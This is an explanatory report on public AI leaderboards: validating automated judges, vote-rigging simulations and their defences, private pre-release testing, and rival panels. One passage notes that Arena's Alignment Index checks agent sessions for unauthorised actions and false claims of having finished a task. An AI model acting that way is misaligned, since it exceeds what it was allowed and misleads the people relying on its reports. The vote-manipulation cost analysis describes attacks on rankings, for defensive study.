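| Plurality only | 75.5% | 34% |
| Majority | 80% | 38% |
| Everyone | 93% | 63% |

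Automated judges matched people best where people agreed with each other. Part of this is unavoidable, because when five raters split narrowly, five other raters might have picked a different winner. The yes/no figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often people said yes, because a judge that always said yes might also score well.

Across all the dialogues, single judges' ratings correlated rather poorly with human ratings. For content, the correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.40, while a simple measure of similarity in meaning reached 0.58. A statistical model that combined all the automatic measures reached 0.63, but only 0.23 on another set of chatbot conversations. Organisers who build such a model should therefore retest it on each new kind of data.

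If a model judge could tell which items were difficult, an organiser could rely on it for the rest. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, built a system that tries to do this. It starts with a cheap model and estimates how likely people are to agree with the model's verdict. It does this by having the model judge the same item up to five times, each time with different examples of human preferences, and averaging the probabilities. If the estimate is too low, the item goes to a stronger model. If the estimate is still too low for the strongest model, the system gives no verdict.

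The program sets the confidence threshold using about 500 comparisons that people have already judged. It starts with a very strict threshold and relaxes it as long as those comparisons still show, with enough confidence, that the judge disagrees with people less often than a chosen limit. If the new items resemble those 500, the method has at least a 90% chance of keeping disagreement below the limit on the new items that the judge decides.

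On about 5,200 Arena comparisons, GPT-4 alone matched the human vote about 78% of the time. The system matched it more than 80% of the time on the 79% of comparisons it judged, and cheaper models judged most of those. With a target of 85% agreement, it judged 63% of the comparisons. Newer models may be able to judge more at the same level of agreement.

People also disagreed more about the items that the system skipped. When Jung and colleagues collected several human judgments per item, an average of 82% of raters sided with the majority on skipped items, compared with 90% on the others. This suggests that the confidence estimates reflect real difficulty, but the items that the judge handles are therefore not a representative sample. Suppose model A wins 70% of the 79% that the judge handles, and people would split evenly on the rest. A's overall win rate is then 66%, a lead of about 114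 points on Arena's scale, but counting only the judged items would give a lead of 147.

The organiser therefore needs human votes on at least a sample of the skipped items. The published system doesn't send those items to people, but adding that step would be easy. The guarantee also covers only the total number of disagreements, so the judge can still distort the ranking if most of them favour the same model.

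### Correcting many machine ratings with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference uses a judge on every item but corrects its average with a smaller number of human ratings. Suppose L items have both a human rating y and a judge's rating g, while another U items have only the judge's rating. As Gao and colleagues present it, the estimate is

θ̂ = λ × (average of g over the U items) + average of (y − λ × g) over the L items

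The first part comes from the judge's ratings, and the second is the error that people found in them. The weight λ controls how much the judge's ratings count, and when λ is 0, only the human ratings count.

Suppose an automated judge prefers model A in 60% of 10,000 comparisons. People and the judge both rate another 400, where people prefer A 54% of the time and the judge prefers A 61% of the time. With λ at 1, the estimate is 60 + (54 − 61) = 53%. This removes the judge's 7-point bias towards A, provided that the 400 comparisons are a random sample.

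Without such a correction, a large number of machine ratings can give false confidence. Gao and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals from the ratings of GEMBA, which uses a language model to judge translation quality. The intervals were very narrow, but they contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. With the human correction, they contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human ratings alone.

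The saving depends on how closely the judge tracks people from item to item. If machine ratings are plentiful and the organiser chooses the best λ, the share of human ratings saved is about the square of the correlation between human and machine ratings. For a simple choice between two evenly matched models, that works out as follows:

| How often the judge matches people | Correlation | Human votes saved |
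|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0.37 | 13% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 36% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 64% |

The first row is realistic. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2's choices matched human preferences 68.34% of the time. A judge like that would reduce the number of votes needed for an interval of plus or minus 5 points from 385 to about 333. That reduction is useful when the raters are a panel of doctors, but the panel is still needed. The reduction depends only on how well the judge predicts the raters' votes, so a judge that is more accurate than the raters doesn't reduce the number further.

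A judge's ratings can also help an organiser choose which items people rate. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted items into ten groups by the judge's score, sampled the same proportion of each group for human rating, and combined the groups' human averages. This prevents the human sample from containing too many easy wins for one model by chance. The sampling captured most of the benefit of the judge's scores, since correcting the estimate afterwards reduced its mean squared error by only a further 1% to 5%.

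More ambitious designs collect extra human ratings where they seem most useful. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends collecting more for the kinds of items whose human ratings the judge predicts poorly. Liu and colleagues found that unequal sampling sometimes helped a great deal, but increased the error when the judge was confident about items on which human ratings varied a lot.

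Learning from a small pilot round reduced the average error for 17 of 19 systems on a test of whether answers were supported by their cited sources. But the 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time, and more accurate scores for individual systems didn't always make it easier to pick the best one.

A live leaderboard may choose the next pair of models based on earlier votes, but most earlier versions of prediction-powered inference assume that the sampling plan doesn't depend on the results so far. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings that use this kind of adaptive sampling.

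### When the human ratings are wrong

Organisers often want a model judge because they doubt the human ratings, but all of these methods treat those ratings as the standard. The methods can therefore show that a judge behaves like the raters, but they can't show whether the raters are right.

Suppose again that answer A is correct and answer B contains an error but reads better. If only 5% of raters notice the error, A wins 43% of the votes. An automated judge that always catches the error would prefer A on 100% of such items. Prediction-powered inference would treat the 57-point difference as the judge's bias and correct the estimate back to 43%. The Alternative Annotator Test would probably reject this judge and accept a worse one that misses the error, as most raters do.

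Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately choose weak raters to make a model look good. They ask researchers to report how much the raters agreed, and to use a smaller ε and more items when agreement is low. These steps help when raters are inconsistent, but not when they agree because they share a mistake or secretly copied answers from the same chatbot.

To avoid circular validation, an organiser needs some evidence that doesn't come from the same kind of rater. They can plant known errors in a sample of answers and measure how often the human raters and the automated judge each catch them. They can also give specialists enough time and tools to check a small set of answers properly, then compare the raters' and the judge's assessments with the specialists' findings. Neither method works well for a wedding toast or a short story, where the raters' preferences may be the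 only standard.

### Downloads, retries and corrections

How people respond to an answer might indicate its quality without anyone having to judge it. On 4 June 2026, Arena launched Agent Arena, a leaderboard for models working as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a command line. Its signals include whether users download the files a model produces, express disapproval, retry, or correct the model.

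These signals require no extra clicks from unpaid visitors, and they reflect whether the work was useful to the person who asked for it. But they are ambiguous. Someone may download a file because it is good or to check whether it is. A user who retries may be dissatisfied or may want a second version. Users also won't correct errors they never notice, so behaviour is no better than voting at detecting those errors.

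Arena has already had to revise two of its signals, including its "Steerability" score. Until 30 September, this score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user pointed it out, so models that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and a model that made none earned no credit. For example, a model that needed correcting on 40 turns out of 100 and fixed 32 of the mistakes would score 80%. A model that needed correcting on only 5 and fixed 3 would score 60%, although most users would prefer it. The new score covers every turn that Arena can judge, and counts repeated corrections more heavily than a single correction that the model resolves immediately.

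On 12 October Arena replaced "Bash Recovery", which measured how many turns a model took to recover from a failed instruction on the command line, with "Bash Reliability", which measures failures per instruction. The old score ignored sessions in which nothing had gone wrong, and it counted any later success as a recovery, even one unrelated to the original failure. The rules for detecting failures also flagged some correct tests and searches that rightly found nothing, and they missed errors hidden inside chains of commands. The change shifted many models' scores.

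A language model now decides whether each instruction failed by considering its purpose, its outcome and the cause of any error. This should be more accurate than fixed rules, but it again requires validating a model judge. Arena's announcement doesn't report how often the judge agrees with people who examined the same sessions. Command-line errors are easier to verify than preferences, so having programmers check a few hundred sessions would provide good evidence of the judge's accuracy.

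On 8 October, Arena added an Alignment Index, which checks agent sessions for unauthorised actions, false attribution and false claims to have finished a task. Users may never notice these failures, so votes and corrections would not reliably reveal them.

The number of recorded events can also make such scores look more precise than they are. One agent session may contain dozens of instructions, and a model that misunderstands its task at the start may fail at many of them. With 50 instructions per session and a correlation of 0.2 between their outcomes, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. A score based on 10,000 instructions would then be about as precise as one based on 930 independent ones.

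## Deliberate manipulation of public votes

Collecting more votes makes a score more precise, but it doesn't help if someone casts many adversarial votes for or against a chosen model. Arena hides the models' names to prevent this, but models have different writing styles, and a voter who recognises one can vote for it every time. Developers know their own models best, so they can raise their own model's score more easily than they can lower a rival's.

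Developers have a motive to manipulate votes because a high rank brings them publicity, customers and funding. People who bet on leaderboard results also have a motive. In 2026, Struct, a site that tracks prediction markets, listed a market with $77,500 in trades on whether Anthropic's next Claude Mythos model would enter Arena's leaderboard with at least 1,530 points.

### What the simulations assume

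Researchers have mostly studied the risk by adding or changing votes in copies of Arena's public records. Zhao and colleagues used the same 55,000 votes as in their study of careless voting. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) and *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) each used about 1.7 million. The newest simulation, *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), used just over 100,000.

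| Simulation | Models | Where the attacker votes dishonestly | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 64 | Contests that include the promoted model | Three models rise 4, 7 and 11 places when the attacker controls 10% of the votes |
| Huang, Nasr and colleagues | 129 | Contests that include the promoted model | The second-ranked model reaches first place with 696 votes |
| Min and colleagues | 129 | Every contest | Models rise about 10 places on average with 20,000 votes |
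| Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues | 55 | Every contest | Models rise by up to 20 places with at most 10,000 votes |

Zhao and colleagues' results are hard to interpret. Their table shows Llama-2-13b-chat rising eleven places, from 39th to 28th, but labels this a rise of nine, and their abstract mentions changes of only up to five. With 1% adversarial votes, one of the models the votes were meant to promote fell two places, so chance must also have affected the ranks.

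The 10% probably means that the attacker voted in a tenth of all contests and voted dishonestly only when the promoted model appeared. The three models together appeared in less than a tenth of the data, so the attacker would have cast fewer than 200 dishonest votes per model on average. The 10% probably doesn't mean 5,500 votes for one model, because that many would have lifted any of the three close to the top.

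Min and colleagues' attacker also voted dishonestly in contests between other models. Arena fits all the scores together, so a vote against a close rival can help the promoted model. When the attacker voted dishonestly only in contests with the promoted model, 20,000 new votes raised that model by about four places instead of ten. Sometimes a few hundred votes were enough to improve a model's rank.

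These figures assume that the attacker always knows which models are competing, and most of the promoted models were far from the top. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, the attacker had to guess which ones were competing, and the average gain was three to five places.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues found that small gains in rank took far fewer votes than large ones. Many models could rise two or three places with fewer than 2,000 votes, or 2% of the data. Models in second to fourth place were harder to move, partly because they had already been in more contests. The researchers also simulated attackers who choose prompts that suit a model or enter extra models in the ranking. Combining all three kinds of manipulation raised one model by 45 places.

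Real attackers can add votes, but they can't change other people's votes or choose which models compete. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that if attackers could choose which models compete, nine extra votes would be enough to change the leader in the 55,000-vote dataset. In three of their seven datasets, the method found no way to change the leader by adding up to 5% more votes.

### Why 696 votes take 45,000 prompts

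An attacker who votes only when the promoted model appears has to submit many prompts without voting. In the simulation by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, moving the second-ranked model into first place took 696 votes and about 45,000 prompts, or 65 prompts per vote. This is the expected rate, since a random pair from 129 models includes a given model about once in 65 draws.

Usage limits can therefore make this attack much harder than it would seem from the number of votes alone. Suppose a site allows 20 prompts per account per day. Casting 696 votes would take 35 account-days if every prompt led to a useful vote, but submitting 45,000 prompts would take 2,250 account-days, which is equivalent to using 75 accounts to the limit for a month.

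This protection is weaker if the attacker also votes in contests between other models, because then almost every prompt can lead to a useful vote. Min and colleagues' vote count includes every contest the attacker enters, but Huang, Nasr and colleagues' count does not. The gap between "about a thousand" and "hundreds" therefore understates the difference between the two attacks, though the two teams promoted different models.

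Huang, Nasr and colleagues express the attacker's total cost as

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action + c_preparation

Here N is the number of actions, m is the number that one account can perform before the site stops it, and the other terms are the costs of an account, an action and the initial preparation. The brackets denote rounding up to a whole number of accounts. On a site with no defences, one account is enough and each action costs almost nothing, so nearly all of the estimated $440 is for preparation. Arena, however, has always had some defences.

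A site can make manipulation more expensive by refusing to count votes on repeated prompts. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that each new prompt would cost the attacker about $2.20, or roughly $99,000 for 45,000 prompts. This estimate may be too high, because Min and colleagues' attacker also succeeded with prompts it hadn't prepared for. Even $99,000 would not stop a large developer that valued first place highly, though the risk of exposure might deter it.

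### Defences and their cost to honest visitors

When Huang, Nasr and colleagues reported the problem in August 2024, Arena already had Cloudflare bot protection, limits on use and a test for malicious users. It has since added other measures.

| Defence | Arena's use of it | Cost to honest visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Bot checks | Cloudflare before August 2024, and Google's reCAPTCHA by late 2024 | Delays, and some people may fail the check |
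| Daily vote limits | By late 2024, for each network address | People in the same home or office may share one limit |
| Login | Being added in early 2025 | Less anonymity, which may change who votes and what they ask |
| Limits on repeated prompts | The commonest 0.1% of prompts by late 2024, and 0.5% from July 2025 | Honest votes on common questions may not count |

On 13 October 2024, Zhao and colleagues got a program past Arena's bot checks. It submitted 100 prompts to the live site and voted on the answers, always choosing a tie to avoid contaminating the data. Arena has since changed its defences, so this test doesn't show how well the current ones work.

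Requiring voters to log in makes each extra account harder to get, especially if the site asks for a phone number or an established social media profile. Most honest visitors already have one, so the requirement adds little work for them. But people may ask different questions when the site knows who they are, and some may not vote at all. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an older page that the company has since replaced, described the planned login as optional. An optional login does little to stop an attacker unless votes from people who don't log in count for less.

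The same page lists Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many people, as a particular concern. Limits on use work only if the site can tell people apart, and they have to be generous enough for enthusiasts. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest basing the limit on ordinary use, for example the median, but a limit at the median would restrict the busier half of honest visitors. According to Arena's FAQ in September 2026, visitors could still submit as many prompts and votes as they liked, which suggests any limits are loose.

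Statistical filters can catch people who vote unusually, but in simulations they caught crude attackers much more reliably than careful ones. Huang, Nasr and colleagues found that adding random noise to the published scores made careful attackers easier to detect but also made the public ranking less accurate.

Min and colleagues tried discarding individual votes that went strongly against the existing scores. Their strictest rule removed any vote for a model whose predicted chance of winning was below 30%. Under this rule, the strongest attacks gained six or seven places instead of nine or ten. The rule would also seriously distort honest data. If a model really wins 75% of its contests against another, discarding all its losses makes it appear to win every time.

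Publishing votes can also help attackers. In Min and colleagues' more realistic simulation, attackers who had the full voting history gained about five places, compared with three for those who had only the published scores. Under its older policy, LMArena promised to share all the votes behind the leaderboard from July 2025, so that anyone could reproduce it. Under the current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena promises only a fraction of the data it collects. Withholding votes may hinder attackers, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check for manipulation.

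Huang, Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that no defence can stop an attacker who pays enough real people to vote. A platform can only make manipulation more expensive and easier to detect.

### Why new models are easier to move

Most of the nine million votes behind Arena's text leaderboard do little to protect a model that arrived last week. Suppose a model has won half of its n contests against equally strong opponents, and an attacker wants to raise its win rate to q. The number of extra wins needed is

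k = n × (q − ½) / (1 − q)

The table starts from 1,000 votes, Arena's minimum for listing a model. It uses two leads from November 2026, when first place was 7 points ahead of second and 34 points ahead of fifteenth.

| Honest votes the model already has | Extra wins to gain 7 points | Extra wins to gain 34 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21 | 108 |
| 10,000 | 206 | 1,081 |
| 50,000 | 1,028 | 5,404 |

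This ignores the weights Arena gives to different pairings, but the simulation by Huang, Nasr and colleagues shows a similar pattern. It took 557 adversarial votes to move a model with 14,514 votes from first to second place, and 3,125 to move one with 77,509 votes from third to fourth. Both are about 4% of the model's existing votes, although the similarity is partly luck because the gaps between neighbouring models differed.

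New models may also appear more often. In Zhao and colleagues' live test, about 20% of the responses came from two Yi-Lightning models that were released two days later. Each must have appeared in roughly 20 of the 100 contests, so an attacker promoting one of them would have needed only about five prompts per useful vote, instead of 65. A limit on prompts would therefore have offered much less protection. Honest visitors would also have seen these models more often, so the attacker's share of the votes on them need not have been larger.

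The number of honest votes a new model receives during an attack therefore matters more than the platform's total. Counting comparisons from ordinary chats, as Arena has done since May 2026, should help because it increases the number of daily votes. Waiting for more than 1,000 votes before listing a model would also help, but developers and readers want scores soon after a release.

Readers can partly protect themselves by checking the confidence interval. With 1,000 votes, it extends about 21 points on either side of the score, so a 7-point gain is well within the uncertainty. A larger attack can still produce a convincing lead, because the interval is calculated as if every vote were honest.

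Since September 2025, Arena has also labelled new scores "preliminary" when they are based on votes collected before the model's public release. The label means that the score may change, and it stays until enough fresh votes arrive. Arena doesn't apply it to models that it first tests after their release.

### Whether anyone has done it

Arena stated in a note in a January 2025 paper by Huang, Nasr and colleagues that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, co-wrote the paper. The statement is some evidence that large, clumsy attacks had not occurred, but weak evidence about careful ones, which the tests in the same paper often failed to detect.

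An anonymous forum user has claimed to have rigged votes and made thousands of dollars by betting on the ranking. Arena responded that this kind of attack would fail, and the claim remains unconfirmed. Arena's changelog, which covers July 2025 to October 2026, lists several new filters but no confirmed attack. If Arena published which models its discarded votes had favoured, outsiders could better judge how often people try to rig the votes.

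## Open platforms and closed panels

Most defences against vote manipulation restrict who may vote. A platform can also choose whether to restrict who writes the prompts, who enters models and who sees the data.

| What is open | What the platform gains | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | Millions of votes at little cost | Careless and adversarial votes from a self-selected public |
| Writing prompts | Real, varied and current requests | Repeated prompts, and a mix that changes over time |
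| Entering models | Quick coverage of many developers' models | Developers can test many versions and publish only the best |
| Seeing the data | Outsiders can check the ranking | Developers can train on the data, and attackers can study it |

Few leaderboards are open in all four ways. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) classifies both Arena's and Scale AI's leaderboards as private evaluation because each operator hides part of the process.

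### Who votes on whose prompts

Since March 2026, Arena has let only the person who wrote a prompt vote on the resulting videos. That person knows best what the video should show, but the change ended a rare source of multiple votes on the same pair of videos, which Arena could have used to compare prompt writers' votes with other people's.

Letting visitors write prompts keeps the test current, but many prompts repeat. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 197,217 prompts that Arena had sent to Cohere's models over six months. Removing duplicates cut the total by 20% on average, and 7.3% of December's prompts reappeared word for word in January. A developer who sees this month's prompts therefore knows something about next month's test. Most of the researchers work for Cohere, which develops models that Arena ranks.

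### Private tests before release

Developers can put an unreleased model on Arena under a code name and see its score before deciding what to release. To identify these developers, Singh and colleagues collected 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 models to Meta, 10 to Google and none to an academic laboratory. Meta's total was 43 when they included Arena's vision leaderboard.

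Models can be wrong about their maker. These months were also probably unusually busy for Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. But private testing was common. By April 2025, Arena had run more than 300 pre-release tests, compared with about 400 evaluations of public models.

Singh and colleagues accused LMArena of an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. LMArena denied this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that large laboratories submit more because they build more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

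This shows that Cohere had access by 2025, but not that every developer had known about the option. Cohere's researchers say they had never tested privately before they began studying the practice. LMArena also promised that a future version of its policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the old wording did not make this clear.

### The best of ten equal models

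Private testing can raise a score even if no variant is better than the others. Suppose a developer submits ten copies of one model and publishes the highest score. Each copy's score is the model's true score plus a random error, so the published score is on average about 1.5 standard errors above the true score. The table shows the expected gain on Arena's scale when the model's true win rate is near 50%.

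| Identical copies tested | Gain in standard errors | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

The usual confidence interval doesn't account for this, because it treats the published copy as the only one tested.

Real variants differ in quality, so choosing the highest-scoring one also tends to select a better model. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each variant gets 1,000 votes. The highest-scoring of ten will score about 23 points above the average variant, and about 10 of those points will be real and 13 will be luck.

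Singh and colleagues simulated the effect but reported the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. The objection is sound, because a 100-point gain from ten variants would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, six times the sampling error with 1,000 votes.

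LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is close to the 14 points in the table, and accounting for ties would bring the figures closer. A gain of 11 points is larger than the 7-point lead that the first-placed model held in November 2026, although LMArena called such gains minimal.

LMArena also said that the bias quickly disappears as new votes arrive, but it shrinks only in proportion to the share of old votes. If 3,000 pre-release votes overstate a score by 11 points, another 3,000 votes will halve the error, and reducing it to about one point will take 27,000 new votes in total. Counting only votes cast after the developer had chosen a variant would remove the bias immediately. Arena can do this, as it showed in July 2026 when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

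Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is true but doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can publish the higher score benefits from that noise. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors, so at least some of it probably reflected a real difference between the versions.

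LMArena's better argument was that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Private testing does give them useful feedback before a release, but the variant that Arena's voters like most may not be the best for other users, as the experimental Llama 4 Maverick showed. Developers could still use private tests to choose a variant if Arena based the public score on fresh votes.

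### Training on visitors' prompts

Each Arena contest sends a visitor's prompt to two models, and a developer that runs its own model receives the prompt directly. So developers collect more prompts if they enter more variants or if Arena shows their models more often. Cohere collected 5.9% of prompts when it entered one variant and 19.4% when it entered three.

Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of contests, compared with a high of 3.3% for the small developer Reka.

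LMArena said that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve visitors' experience. It also disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models, putting the share at 40.9%. The two sides mostly disagree about which models count as "open". Singh and colleagues' similar figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding those with downloadable weights raises it to 38.6%, close to LMArena's number. Neither point changes the fact that a few companies received much more data than everyone else.

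To test how useful the data was, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model, replacing part of the usual training mix with Arena conversations. GPT-4o then compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test |
|---|---|---|
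| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, hence the paper's claim of a 112% gain. LMArena correctly replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show a gain of that size on Arena itself. The researchers note that ArenaHard's rankings correlate 98.6% with Arena's, but a test can rank existing models well and still exaggerate the effect of training on similar prompts.

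The experiment makes it likely that Arena data helps on Arena, since the prompts come from the same source. It is weaker evidence that the benefit is confined to Arena. The researchers infer this from the flat MMLU scores, but a model can become much better at conversation without improving on multiple-choice questions. They also didn't test whether conversations from another source would have helped as much.

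### Models that disappear

Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 88% of models with downloadable weights, 89% of fully open-source models and 80% of proprietary ones.

A model retired from Arena keeps a score based on the prompts users sent while it was active, and those prompts change over time. The share in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. Suppose a model wins 40% of its contests in English and 60% in other languages. It would win 45% overall with the earlier mix and 49% with the later one, a difference of about 27 rating points that its score would not reflect if it were retired early.

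A retired model's old results affect the scores of the models it faced. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking. The researchers invented the win rates, so the simulation shows that this can happen but not how much it has distorted Arena. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly, and Arena now keeps a public list of them.

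### Arena's rules in late 2026

The list of retired models was one of five changes that Singh and colleagues requested. The table compares their requests with the rules Arena now publishes.

| Request | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every tested variant's score | Arena reports an unreleased model's results privately, and its developer may withdraw it |
| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time | Developers may test several, within the limits of Arena's system |
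| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | Arena reserves the right to retire models and sets no shares |
| Choose pairs that most reduce uncertainty | Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, with some adjustments |
| List all retired models | Arena does this |

Arena's main answer to selective publication is to label models "preliminary" if it tested them before their release. LMArena had first proposed a label only for developers who tested more than ten models at once, which would have lasted until 2,000 fresh votes arrived. The current rule covers any model that Arena tested anonymously, but the label lasts until there are "enough" fresh votes, and Arena doesn't say how many that is. Readers also don't learn how many variants the developer tried.

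Other rules prevent some of the earlier problems. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test, and Arena will publish the score. To get a leaderboard score before a model's official release, a developer must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model, and must make it available within two weeks.

Arena requires every contest to include at least one public model, and at least 20% of contests to be between two public models. Up to 80% could therefore include an unreleased model whose score may never be published. Arena also gives the developers of unreleased models conversation data to help them improve, but releases only a fraction of the data it collects to the public. The companies with the strongest reason to train on the data may therefore see it before independent researchers do.

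### Who pays Arena

Arena began selling evaluations to AI laboratories and other businesses in September 2025. By June 2026 the service's annualized revenue was $100 million, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Customers pay according to use, so a large laboratory that was unhappy with Arena could quickly cut its spending. The company has raised $150 million from investors including Felicis, the University of California's investment office and Andreessen Horowitz.

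TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* mentions "structural neutrality", which is apparently Arena's term for its independence from its customers. Some of Arena's rules limit what money can buy. The code that calculates the rankings is public, and no developer can stop a released model from being tested. But the rules don't mention payment, or require the staff who sell evaluations to be separate from those who decide how often a model appears or when to retire it.

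Paying Arena could also help a developer without any change to the rules, because the paid service provides detailed analyses of what Arena's users like, which developers can use to build models that win more votes. If Arena named its customers and published the number of private tests each has run, outsiders could check whether paying companies do unusually well.

Running an open platform without such customers is difficult. Yupp, a rival that let people use models for free and sold evaluations to laboratories, announced on 31 March 2026 that it was shutting down. *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Yupp had attracted more than 1.3 million users but not enough demand for its product.

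### SEAL Showdown

Scale AI launched SEAL Showdown in September 2025 as an alternative to leaderboards that, in its view, reflect the tastes of hobbyists. Voters come from Outlier, the company's platform for people who help train AI. They get free access to leading models, and the site occasionally prompts them to compare the model they are using with another. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) quotes a product manager who says voting is voluntary and unpaid.

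Showdown is closed to the general public, but its voters still write their own prompts. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), each voter must verify their identity and may have only one account. These rules make it harder for one person to pose as several voters, but they don't make voters more careful.

*Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025) describes the platform's rankings as representative. The voters come from more than 100 countries, but 89% of them have been to college and only 7% are 55 or older. The report also overstates how many have an advanced or professional degree. It puts the share at more than half, but its "professional" category includes people with a bachelor's degree who work in a professional field.

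Scale AI has its own commercial interests. It sells data and evaluations to AI developers, and Meta invested $14.3 billion in it in 2025. OODA Loop's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* reports that Scale then lost notable customers and might use Showdown to regain influence. Showdown's first results did not obviously favour Meta, whose Llama 4 Maverick came second to last of 13 models.

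### HUMAINE

Prolific's HUMAINE leaderboard is the study in which Petrova and colleagues found large differences between age groups. It is more representative of American and British adults than Showdown because it recruits participants by demographic group and uses census weights.

Participants earned £9 an hour. They chose a topic, exchanged at least three messages with two unnamed models, and then compared the models on five questions. GPT-4o-mini checked for one-word messages, copied text and other signs of low effort, and warned participants who showed them. Those who got three warnings, less than 1.6% of the sample, were removed. This check could miss people who wrote good messages and then compared the models carelessly.

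A session took about 15 minutes, so each comparison cost roughly £2.25 in pay. Collecting the 1,000 votes Arena requires for a model would therefore cost about £2,250, and collecting the nine million votes on its text leaderboard would cost over £20 million. A paid panel is affordable for checking a few important models but hard to run at Arena's scale.

Petrova and colleagues published their full dataset, so other researchers can check the ranking. They also criticise Arena for relying on anonymous volunteers and brief conversations. Their employer, Prolific, recruits participants and also designs evaluations for leading AI laboratories, according to its *Your Models Are Outgrowing Your Evaluations*. It therefore competes with Arena for the same kind of customer.

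### Where the rankings differ

The leaderboards sometimes rank models differently because their operators use different statistical methods. HUMAINE ranked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first. In September 2025, Showdown also ranked it first by raw votes, but fourth after Scale AI corrected for length, formatting and loading time. After an update that added several models, it was tied for first without the correction and 12th with it. Comparing rankings that use the same corrections would help show whether such a gap comes from different voters.

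The correction doesn't explain why GPT-5 performed differently on the two platforms. On Arena's Expert leaderboard, it was within four points of Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Showdown, the default version of GPT-5 ranked 19th of 22 models with the correction and 18th without it, according to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown: Insights from GPT-5*. Its rank worsened with more reasoning, from 14th on the "low" setting to 19th on "medium" and 21st on "high", though low and medium were tied before the correction.

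The prompts may partly explain the difference. Arena's Expert leaderboard uses the hardest questions on Arena, while most of Showdown's need no more than a high school or college education. But GPT-5 also ranked only 16th on Showdown's coding prompts. And when Scale AI asked annotators to write prompts to test GPT-5, GPT-5 still lost most of its contests against 11 of 12 opponents. Having both groups of voters judge the same answers would show whether the difference comes from the voters or the prompts.

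Scale AI also reports rankings for different groups, but these are easy to misread. ChatGPT and Claude tied for first on most continents, and Gemini tied with them in Africa and Oceania. Showdown treats models as tied when their confidence intervals overlap, and small groups have wide intervals. Only 8.6% of voters were in Africa and 2.1% in Oceania, so Gemini's first place there may reflect a shortage of votes rather than local preferences. Gemini also tied for first among people over 50, another small group, but that result is more credible because HUMAINE found a similar pattern with much larger samples of older people.

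### What verification might cost

Whether an open platform should verify its voters depends on how many people would leave and how the remaining voters would differ. Scale AI's technical report doesn't give the number of people its checks deterred. Comparing Showdown with Arena can't reveal it either, since the two recruit from different populations.

Requiring voters to log in could be worthwhile even if half of the visitors left, provided that the login stopped adversarial votes. For a model with 50,000 votes, halving that number would increase the margin of error from about 3 points to 4.3. If 1% of the votes on an evenly matched model are adversarial and all favour it, they raise its rating by about 3.5 points.

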